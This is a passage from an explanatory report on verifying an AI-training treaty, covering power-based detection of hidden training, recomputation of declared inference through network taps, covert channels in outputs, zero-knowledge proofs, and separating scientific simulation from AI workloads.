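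Inspectors can avoid this problem by bringing their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of a single H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory. The coil picks up the current's magnetic field, and they sampled its signal ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 25 tasks unrelated to AI and 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

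The detector sorted these recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had no examples of. Accuracy was still about 95% when the sampling rate was reduced to about 38,000 samples a second, so inspectors could use cheaper equipment.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested each disguise with a detector that had examples only of the other three. The detectors caught at least 99% of the training for three disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

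These disguises reduce training speed by 28% to 69%. If a large run slowed by the same proportion, 5,000 H100s would take between 8 and 19 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, instead of about six. That would give inspectors more time to find the run, although a determined government might accept the delay.

Outside sensors require inspectors to have physical access to the hardware, probably all the time, and provide only one stream of data, while the chip's counters provide nine. Sensors and counters work better together. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a plug-in power meter and compared its readings with the chip's own. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. During several kinds of disguised training, it used 180 to 230 watts, and the chip's counters recorded none of the increase.

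### Recording what the chips are allowed to do

A detector that relies on examples may fail on work that differs from them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used new recordings from an H200 to test two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One, which they had strengthened against disguises, caught the hidden training but also labelled all of the permitted prompt reading as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed the best-hidden run entirely. An inspector could not have predicted from the detectors themselves which result to expect.

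Kimpson instead proposes recording the operator's declared work and treating any other pattern as suspicious, which requires no examples of cheating. The test used one H200, a small language model with 168 million weights, and 23.4 hours of recordings. The permitted work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The monitor compared each five-second stretch with recordings of this work and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches did not resemble them.

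On the day of the main test, the recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor found all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Even a large facility could do little prohibited training in 3 seconds, so such a delay would be short enough to enforce almost any cap.

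But the method depends on good recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that mistake immediately, but others are much harder to notice. With one faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. An operator could corrupt the recordings to produce the same result, so the absence of alarms is not evidence that nothing is wrong.

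Inspectors could supervise the recording so that the operator cannot interfere with it. They should record on several days, because a monitor using a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. They could also test the monitor periodically by running known training on the chip. In such a test, Kimpson's working monitor flagged all of the known training, and the one with faulty recordings flagged 0.17%. The test training has to resemble what a cheat would run, because a partly faulty monitor can catch obvious training and still miss better-hidden training.

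The approach suits an inference-only rule, under which inspectors already keep a list of approved models. The operator would declare every kind of work in advance, and inspectors would record the power use of each. Inspectors would have more to record as the list of declared work grew, because permitted work missing from the recordings sets off alarms. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. A company that serves a dozen models and often updates the software that runs them might need new recordings every few weeks.

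An alarm in this system means that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate and which may turn out to be an honest mistake.

### One meter for a whole building

A facility with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 clamps for Kimpson's method. A single meter on the building's supply would be far simpler, but it records the combined power of every load. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this case because they had no measurements from a real facility with an outside meter. They generated five-minute power traces for two versions of a data centre. One large training run accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power in the first version, and inference replaced it in the second. Small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the other 10% in both.

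A large run's rhythm drifts as chips heat up or a slow one delays the rest, so the detector has to follow it. It cuts each trace into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies. It then looks for the best path through the frames. A path gains points in each frame if its chosen frequency stands out from the others, and loses a point for every step it moves to a neighbouring frequency. The score is

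(total prominence of the chosen frequencies − number of steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

Training scores highly because its power signal has one strong frequency that persists and changes slowly. Inference scores lower because it produces many brief peaks, and a path that jumps between them loses too many points. The method comes from sonar, and astronomers also use it to search for gravitational waves.

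Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm level so that 1% of the inference traces triggered it. At that level, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of the runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

A basic meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes would be useless for this purpose.

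The simulation included eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95% of the traces in 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise hid 73% of the five-minute traces. But a large training run lasts for days, so inspectors can combine the evidence from many traces. With a day of traces and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, they would catch 87% of the runs that used this disguise. Watching for longer would add little, because nearly all of the remaining runs looked too much like inference for the test ever to flag them.

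The most effective way to disguise training needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model, which would stretch a six-day run to more than 11 days. A related disguise needed 267% more, and the detector still caught every run within six hours. But Kimpson and colleagues measured these increases on a model with only 30 million weights, and adjusting the training settings cut the 93% to 81%. A government with several years to develop better disguises might reduce it further.

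The simulation also leaves out the small hidden runs that matter most under a low cap. Its smallest hidden run took up a fifth of the facility's AI power, whereas a cheat who diverted one chip in twenty would use about 5%. Inspectors could address this by metering each hall or row of racks separately, so that a small run makes up a larger share of a meter's reading. They would also have to rule out innocent causes, since some other workloads draw power in a similar rhythm to training.

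Equipment that protects the electricity grid also makes hidden training harder to detect. Sudden swings of many megawatts can damage generators, so data centres have good reason to smooth them. Jensen and colleagues built a rack power supply with a battery that turns an 80% drop in load into a gradual change lasting tens of seconds. Nvidia's GB300 racks already contain capacitors that absorb swings lasting up to 60 milliseconds. Software can also give the chips extra work whenever their power use falls too low, but this wastes energy and smooths only some of the swings.

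A building meter could therefore miss a training run that nobody had tried to hide. If a battery smooths the power swings, inspectors can put their meter between the battery and the chips, where the load still swings. Software smoothing is harder to deal with because it changes how much power the chips draw. Inspectors might have to prohibit it, which should be acceptable in a facility that serves customers and has no training pulses to smooth.

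### Measuring how much computing took place

If a rule allows small training runs, signs of training do not prove a violation, so inspectors have to know how large the run is. The building's meter would record the rhythm in power use from a permitted run as well as a prohibited one, and inspectors could not tell from it how many operations the chips performed.

Total energy looks like a natural way to count them, since every operation uses some. The trouble is that the amount varies. In their study of energy use, Kimpson and colleagues measured the same type of 16-bit calculation on an Nvidia A100, and its cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The power a chip uses when it is not calculating varies as well. They derived a limit on the computing that an accurate energy reading could fail to reveal:

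hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ (least energy per hidden operation).

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Given both limits, they calculated that an inspector with only a power meter and confirmation of the declared number format could miss hidden work worth up to 116% of the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of operation run faster than the declared kind. This worst case may be impossible to reach, but in a real test they hid work worth 41% of the chip's capacity.

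The limit falls to 5.9% only if inspectors re-run the declared work on their own hardware, know the chip's clock speed, and can assume that any hidden work resembles the parts of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured. Nobody has a deployable way to check the clock speed independently. Without that check, re-running the work would lower the limit only to about 100%.

Even 5.9% would be too much for a low cap. In a facility with 100,000 H100s, that is about 5.9 × 10^18 operations a second, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in two days. Energy readings could support other records of how much training took place but cannot replace them. Power measurement is therefore much more useful for enforcing a ban on all training than a limit on its size.

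### Too many alarms

A detector that works well on one chip can overwhelm inspectors when they use it on a whole facility. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 100,000 chips each did the same, inspectors would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour,

or about three every second, with no cheating at all. The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

| Monitor | False alarms in the test | At a site with 100,000 chips |
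|---|---|---|
| Chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 3.06% of 30-second readings | 367,000 an hour |
| Current sensor on each chip (Kimpson) | 1 in 8.8 hours | 11,000 an hour |
| One building meter, judged every five minutes (Kimpson and colleagues) | 1% of readings | 3 a day |
| One building meter, judged once a day (Kimpson and colleagues) | 3 in 2,000 simulated days | 1 every two years or so |

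The second row rests on very little evidence. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only false alarm came during that time. It spent less than half an hour generating answers. That period had no false alarms, but it was so short that the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or 630,000 an hour across the facility. A busy data centre mostly generates answers, so its false-alarm rate is largely unknown.

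Inspectors can reduce the number by combining alarms from neighbouring chips. A large training run would set off many monitors together, while most false alarms should come one at a time. Take pods of 128 chips and Kimpson's rate of one alarm per 8.8 chip-hours. The average number of alarms that start in one pod in one minute is m = 128 ÷ (8.8 × 60), or about 0.24. If the alarms are independent, the chance of exactly k in the same minute is

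m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!

If inspectors responded only when at least five chips in a pod triggered an alarm in the same minute, the whole facility would produce about six false alarms a day. If they required ten chips, they would expect fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 years. They would miss training on nine chips or fewer, but nine H100s need about a month to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. Slow links between pods would make it hard to combine such small groups into a larger run.

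False alarms would not be independent, because a software update or a sudden rush of customers could make thousands of chips behave strangely in the same minute. The estimate of one false alarm in 10,000 years is therefore far too optimistic, although the number of false alarms should still fall sharply. Operators could help by announcing updates in advance so that inspectors can make new recordings.

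Inspectors could also watch the total number of flagged chips. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate, about 3,060 of 100,000 chips would be flagged at any moment if none were training. If 5,000 chips were training under the disguise that is hardest to detect, which the detector catches 43% of the time, the total flagged would rise to about 5,000. That increase would be clear even though the detector missed more than half of the chips that were training. But the total would also reach about 5,000 if no chips were training and customers began using the service in a new way that raised the false-alarm rate from 3% to 5%. Inspectors would have to look more closely to find out which had happened.

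Unusual power use is more suspicious if the same pod is also sending more data than usual. Inspectors could also use an alarm to decide where to concentrate other checks, such as re-running a sample of the chip's recorded outputs. This is better than ignoring every alarm until a second signal confirms it, because a cheat could escape that rule by defeating either signal.

### The missing tests

Nobody has published a test of these detectors with an outside meter on a real facility running thousands of chips. Large runs may be easier to find than small ones because their chips' power use rises and falls together, but other equipment and inaccurate readings may make detection harder. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta cluster with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Its buildings contain an uneven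 mix of AI chips, ordinary servers, storage, network equipment and cooling, and the racks' own power supplies consistently report more power than they use. An inspector would have to calibrate each meter and learn the normal power use of each building.

The models in the experiments were also small by current standards. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion weights, and the largest models in the other two experiments on real chips had 21 billion and 168 million. Today's largest models may have trillions. Serving one of them takes many chips that exchange data constantly, which may give inference its own regular pattern of power use. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a group of servers that only processes prompts under steady demand might resemble training. Some services process prompts on separate chips, so this could be a common source of false alarms.

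The studies also tested few kinds of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded models processing prompts but not generating answers, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test a service with many simultaneous users. All the real measurements came from Nvidia chips. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover Huawei's chips and those Google and Amazon design for themselves.

None of the four studies tested reinforcement learning, which is probably the most serious omission. The machines that only generate attempts are running inference, so their power use may give inspectors no reason to suspect them. The machines that update the weights should be easier to recognise, but only if inspectors are monitoring them. Nobody has measured how well the detectors work when the same chips switch between the two tasks.

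Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many chips with an outside meter but do not yet have the equipment. The large AI companies have it, and Meta has already published detailed power measurements from its cluster. These companies could run ordinary services, reinforcement learning and disguised training in one hall for a few weeks while outside researchers tried to tell the workloads apart.

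## Can inspectors check declared inference by re-running it?

Inspectors could check whether a particular answer came from an approved model by repeating the calculation, which is called recomputation. The same model should give the same output from the same input under the same conditions. Inspectors can do this afterwards, and they need to repeat only a small random sample of the calculations. Power readings can't provide this check, though they can show that a chip is behaving unusually.

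### From a customer's request to a repeated calculation

The operator declares which models it will run and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each model's weights. It logs every request and answer. Inspectors cannot rely on the log alone, because the operator could later replace it with a false one. They also need a network tap, a device on the cables that copies or fingerprints the traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a tap at the point where a cluster connects to the outside world. The tap calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, for each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, where trusted machines re-run the requests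 and compare the results. Because altered data would no longer match its hash, the operator cannot alter a record without being detected after learning that inspectors have chosen it.

The design does not require either country to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The operator can therefore confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes.

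The tap also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in packet fields or timing. Some packet fields can hold almost any number, so the tap overwrites them with random values. To generate these values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the tap combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. The tap also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because small delays could encode a message.

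### How many answers to check

Suppose a share p of the logged outputs is false and inspectors check k of them at random. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1% of outputs are false, 500 checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. This probability does not depend on the total number of outputs, so 500 checks work as well for a billion outputs as for a million.

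The smallest share that matters depends on how much data a cheat could send out in false answers. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a cluster with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. A token can carry at most about 17 bits, so the cluster's output could carry up to 73 terabytes a day.

| Share of outputs that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Data they could carry in a day |
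|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 730 gigabytes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 73 gigabytes |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 7.3 gigabytes |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 73 megabytes |

At 0.1%, a cheat could send out a model the size of Llama 3 70B in two days. Even the last row leaves room for the 66-megabyte adapter described earlier. At 500 checks a day, someone who keeps falsifying 0.1% of outputs has a 97% chance of being caught within a week. Sampling therefore works well against large or persistent cheating but poorly against a single small transfer. Inspectors should also sample by token rather than by answer, because a cheat could otherwise hide a whole model in a few very long answers.

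The checks need little computing. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers a sample of 3,200 requests, each with 6,000 tokens of prompt and answer, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Re-running them takes

2 × 10^11 × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP,

which a single H100 at 40% utilisation could do in under three hours. The inspectors' machine also has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, which is faster than writing them one at a time.

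### Why an honest repeat can differ

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

The order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip processes together. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable inference, reports identical outputs in every test on the same type of chip, even on different machines. None of the outputs matched between an A100 and an H100.

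A difference in the last digit can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the two answers diverge from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 different answers.

Commercial services usually leave random sampling on. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A generator produces the noise from a starting number called a seed. If the operator logs the seed, inspectors can reproduce the noise exactly, and only the rounding differences remain.

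### Setting a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues' method allows for those differences. The checker feeds the recorded prompt and answer into the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each position with the same seed. An early mismatch does not affect later positions, because the checker always continues from the recorded text. Each position scores zero if the tokens match, and otherwise scores the gap between the checker's choice and the recorded token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, and where they did not, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

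To set the tolerance, inspectors run the declared model on trusted hardware in every set-up they are willing to accept and see how large the scores become. A batch of answers fails if its average score falls outside that range. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly tell honest runs from runs with weights compressed to four bits each. Smaller changes took more text to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or slightly more randomness than declared, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The change in randomness was harder to detect on a larger Qwen model when the method had to accept both A100s and H200s. Each extra type of chip that inspectors accept lets an operator deviate further from the declared set-up without being caught.

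At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 500 checks a day would produce five false alarms, few enough for inspectors to investigate. A bigger problem is that a tolerance allows hidden messages. Where two or three tokens would all pass, the operator can pick the one that encodes its data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports limiting such messages to less than 0.5% of the data the tokens could otherwise carry, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. In its example, this raises the time to smuggle out a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

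The example assumes a fairly small service. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the same leak would come to about 40 megabits a second in the cluster with 200,000 chips. That is enough to send out a terabyte in under three days, or the 66-megabyte adapter in 13 seconds. At large sites, inspectors would need a nearly exact match.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

Cankaya argues that a re-run can already match the original exactly. In tests of two widely used inference programs on Nvidia chips, repeated runs under the same conditions were identical to the last bit. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it splits the model across chips, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one number per step.

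Inspectors do not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of a small Qwen model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the real chip's exactly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) likewise reproduces the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips. China could therefore check American data centres on processors of its own choosing. American inspectors would need a similar program for Huawei's chips, which neither paper tested.

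This kind of imitation is slow, but the sample is small. Cankaya's figures imply that the 3,200 requests would take about 30 server processors running all day. A sample ten times as large, with texts of 100,000 tokens, would need several thousand processors.

One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large Chinese model, which gave different results on each run because part of its software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Inspectors could require operators to replace such software. Training uses more operations whose order can vary in this way, and Cankaya did not test training.

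Some developers make results independent of batch size. Cankaya puts the slowdown from Thinking Machines' 2025 version at about 20%, well above the 5% reported elsewhere. Inspectors would also lose a useful clue. With ordinary software, an undeclared extra request in a batch can change the rounding of the others, which a re-run would expose. This clue is unreliable for long prompts, because results in Cankaya's tests stopped depending on batch size above roughly 4,000 tokens.

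Another approach is to calculate in whole numbers, so that the order of additions does not affect the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on two processor families. It compares its speed only with a slower version of its own method, so it is unclear how much the approach would slow a commercial service.

### Work that nobody declared

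When a re-run matches the declared answer, inspectors know that the approved model gives that answer to that request, but not whether the chips also did other work. A chip could serve customers for half an hour and then train a model for half an hour, and every answer would still match.

The tap makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, which is all that Cankaya and colleagues claim for their design. A government could still train a model in secret and leave it inside until it abandoned the agreement. Some results are also tiny, since one bit can show which of two training methods worked better. An operator could send such bits by faking hardware failures and choosing where each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips, and each could carry 13 bits. That is over 1,200 yes-or-no results a day, which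 would be plenty for a secret research programme.

Inspectors would therefore have to work out how long the declared requests should have taken and compare the total with the chip-hours available. If the declared work at a site with 100,000 H100s needs only 80,000 of them, the other 20,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours. Services often have such gaps, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity. Even a busy chip may have idle arithmetic units while it generates answers. An operator could also exaggerate how long its declared work takes, so inspectors need to know the fastest achievable speed, but estimating it is an open research problem.

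Inspectors could try to use up spare computing power and memory. They could give idle chips pointless calculations whose results are easy to check, or fill spare memory with random data and demand it back without warning. A trillion-weight model in training takes up at least eight terabytes, and an operator storing the inspectors' data would not have that much memory free.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests accounting for more than 95% of computation in this way, or wiping the memory every few minutes, and says either would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. That claim is more convincing for the largest training runs than for a low cap on training compute, because the remaining 5% of 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in six days. Engineers also cannot yet wipe a rack's memory anywhere near fast enough to do so every few minutes.

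### What engineers have built

Many of the parts for a network tap are already sold. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, stock exchanges use taps that can process and timestamp traffic at 800 gigabits a second. But Cankaya and colleagues had not built their complete device when they published the design in June 2026. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

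*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that in May, Amodo, Lucid Computing and the research organisation RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for re-running inference, and Anthropic has promised one that ties each output to a particular set of weights. The field is still small; in August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described "a small group of engineers".

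AI companies have their own reasons to want software for re-running inference. Karvonen and colleagues note that some companies' versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 matched a reference version's tool use only 61% to 72% of the time. Anthropic missed a fault in its service for weeks. Re-running a sample of answers should reveal both kinds of problem, so companies may pay for much of the software before any treaty exists. But a commercial version would not have to solve the harder problem of withstanding a government that controls the building.

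### Proofs that keep the data hidden

An operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically, without revealing the weights, that an approved model produced a given answer. Inspectors would check the proof instead of re-running the request on a trusted machine.

Producing the proof is very slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. They also cite an estimate that another system would take 41 days, including preparation, for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

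Sampling would reduce the work, because the operator would have to prove only the answers that inspectors choose. At the second system's speed, 500 proving machines could handle 500 answers in about six weeks. That is too slow to stop a training run that ends within hours, and today's leading models are far larger, but it could support audits after the fact. Proving is also getting faster. At the AViD workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described work that makes real-time proofs for leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years. Cankaya, who had planned a verification system around re-running, later wrote that such proofs would be usable sooner than the design had assumed.

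Confidential computing is much faster. The chip uses a built-in secret key to certify which code and model it is running. But inspectors then have to trust the company that made the chip and manages the keys, which would be hard for China to accept if the company is Nvidia. According to the workshop summary, current versions also offer limited protection against physical attacks and do not suit the largest models. Neither method rules out undeclared work by itself, since inspectors cannot tell from a valid proof about one answer what else the chips did that day.

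### Customers, companies and armies

A sample of 3,200 requests a day would include medical questions and unreleased computer code. A machine that re-runs these requests must hold the customers' text and the company's weights. It might leak this data if the inspectors' government built it, or report false matches if the operator did. Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order".

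Inspectors could re-run declared inference on several machines, none of which has to be trusted completely. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* repeats each calculation on different kinds of hardware and cuts the facility off from outside networks. This isolation protects model weights much better than it protects ideas. If it limited leaks to one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak, but a one-page, 2,000-character description of a new training method would take 16 seconds.

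Military inference is even harder to check, because a defence ministry is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors re-run its officers' requests, whatever the safeguards. Even if inspectors saw only hashes of the requests, a sudden rise in the number of hashes might reveal that an operation was under way. But exempting all military chips would leave a large loophole, because a few thousand chips are enough for a prohibited training run.

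Governments could instead check military sites only by methods that reveal little about the workloads, such as counting chips, capping bandwidth and measuring power. The AViD summary notes that power sensors' lack of detail can be an advantage where leaks matter most. Because these checks are weaker, the agreement would have to keep the number of military chips small.

### Instruments or inspectors

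In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the ways of checking an agreement into six layers. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, but that governments should combine several in case one fails.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Most detailed view of what chips do | Untrusted suppliers; some chips may need replacing |
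| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Can work with existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
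| Intelligence services | One country may be able to act alone | Hard for others to confirm |

Baker and colleagues consider only uses that involve thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% utilisation would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the draft treaty's cap on new models. A set of layers that works for their purpose could therefore miss runs that the treaty prohibits.

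Some people think governments could do without most of the instruments. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that is not ready, and whole-lab inspection takes this further. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* suggests putting all the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would work together to set up each chip to run a fixed model. That would avoid most of the cryptography, but moving millions of chips would be a huge undertaking, and both countries would have to trust whoever guarded the site.

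People are also better than automatic checks at judging claims that nobody can define precisely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors attached to AI chips, concedes that an automatic check may be impossible if the claim is not technically precise. One such claim is that a piece of training counts as a repair.

Supporters of instruments reply that nobody can see what a chip is calculating by standing next to it, and that giving inspectors access to everything would reveal the company's methods to a rival. Whistleblowers and interviews also work best when a violation needs many people. As AI systems take over more research, a secret project may need only a few loyal employees, so whistleblowers and interviews will probably become less effective as the danger grows.

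For a simple rule such as inference only, the case for instruments is stronger in the long run, because software can check thousands of answers a day without showing them to anyone. But a tap is useless if the operator has a second, untapped cable, and people have to be on site to find it. Inspectors can also start without the instruments. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to give some assurance with little preparation, while a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

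## Can scientific simulation be told apart from AI training?

Inspectors can check declared inference by re-running it, because an approved model should give the same answer twice. But AI chips also run scientific simulations, which involve no AI model. A simulation uses the laws of physics to calculate how a system changes over many small steps in time. Weather services forecast this way, and researchers use simulations to study new materials and fusion reactors. Countries that have stopped testing nuclear weapons use simulations to judge whether old warheads would still work.

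The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues encourages research in climate modelling, materials science and drug discovery. It also lists "every supercomputer" among the chip clusters that owners would have to declare and open to monitoring. Many supercomputers now use the same chips as AI companies. NVIDIA (2026) advertises its Vera Rubin system as a single platform for both simulations and AI training. One rack can perform 5 × 10^15 operations a second on the 64-bit numbers that simulations have mostly used, and more than 7 × 10^18 on the shorter numbers that AI uses. Buyers include a German centre that studies astrophysics and the environment, an American centre that studies fusion and materials, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which wants one of its machines for national security work.

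### Simulations need the fast links

Slow links between small groups of chips work well for inference, but they would greatly slow a large simulation. Suppose 64 H100s simulate the air in a large cube, and each chip handles a smaller cube with 1,000 points along each edge. Storing five quantities for each point, such as temperature and wind speed, takes 40 gigabytes per chip. At the H100's memory speed, reading and rewriting all this data for one time step takes about 24 milliseconds.

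What happens at the edge of one chip's cube depends on the air next to it, so neighbouring chips must exchange their surfaces at every step. If the 64 chips form a pod inside a larger simulation, the pod's outer surface consists of 96 small faces of 40 megabytes each. Sending these over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes

(96 × 40 × 10^6) ÷ (1.25 × 10^8) ≈ 31 seconds,

more than a thousand times as long as the calculation. Few users could avoid the problem by keeping to one machine. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, cite studies in which only 2% to 20% of supercomputer jobs did so. Inspectors would therefore have to leave the fast links in place, and the owner could use them for a large training run.

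### Long numbers and short ones

Numerical precision is another way to separate the two. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, while the 16-bit formats used in AI hold two or three. Training works with low-precision numbers because small errors tend to average out over many examples. But a simulation may repeat its step millions of times, so rounding errors can build up.

Article VII of the draft would let inspectors restrict the precision of a chip's calculations "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". The draft does not specify a method. Inspectors could monitor which of the chip's arithmetic units are in use, or have the low-precision units switched off at sites that only run simulations.

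The division between simulation and training was never exact. The European weather centre runs its daily forecasts in 32-bit precision, according to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*. Recent chips have made the division less clear. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations a second. The speeds for the three newer chips come from *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026).

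| Nvidia chip | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit speed compared with 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 34 | 989 | 1,979 | 29 times |
| B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 61 times |
| B300 | 1.2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,875 times |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 121 times |

The H100's 64-bit speed roughly doubles when it multiplies matrices. With the B300, Nvidia cut 64-bit speed to about a thirtieth of the B200's and raised 4-bit speed by more than half. Matsuoka (2026) calculates in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* that the B300's memory could supply data for 4 trillion operations a second in a simple grid simulation, but its 64-bit units can do only 1.3 trillion.

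### Rebuilding 64-bit results from short numbers

Software can make up for weak 64-bit units by combining many rough calculations into a precise one. A recent version of this method, the Ozaki scheme, uses remainders so that every multiplication involves only small numbers. For example, to multiply 17 by 23, the software divides each by 7, 11 and 13. The remainders are 3, 6 and 4 for 17, and 2, 1 and 10 for 23. Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing by 7, 11 and 13 again leaves 6, 6 and 1. The only whole number below 1,001 (7 × 11 × 13) with those remainders is 391, which is the product of 17 and 23.

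For 64-bit matrices, the software turns the entries into large whole numbers, multiplies their remainders on the chip's low-precision units and reconstructs the result. Uchino and colleagues need 12 divisors and three 8-bit matrix multiplications for each. Counting one more to choose the scaling, a 64-bit multiplication costs 37 8-bit ones, so a Rubin chip could at best reach

17,500 ÷ 37 ≈ 473 trillion 64-bit operations a second.

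Nvidia expects about 200 trillion in practice, as TechBriefly (2026) reports, still six times what the chip's 64-bit units can do.

Nvidia added an earlier version of the method to its standard mathematics library in October 2025. The library checks each multiplication and uses emulation only when it is faster and at least as accurate, so scientists do not have to change their programs. Quantum Espresso, a widely used materials program, ran 1.5 times as fast with emulation on one Nvidia chip.

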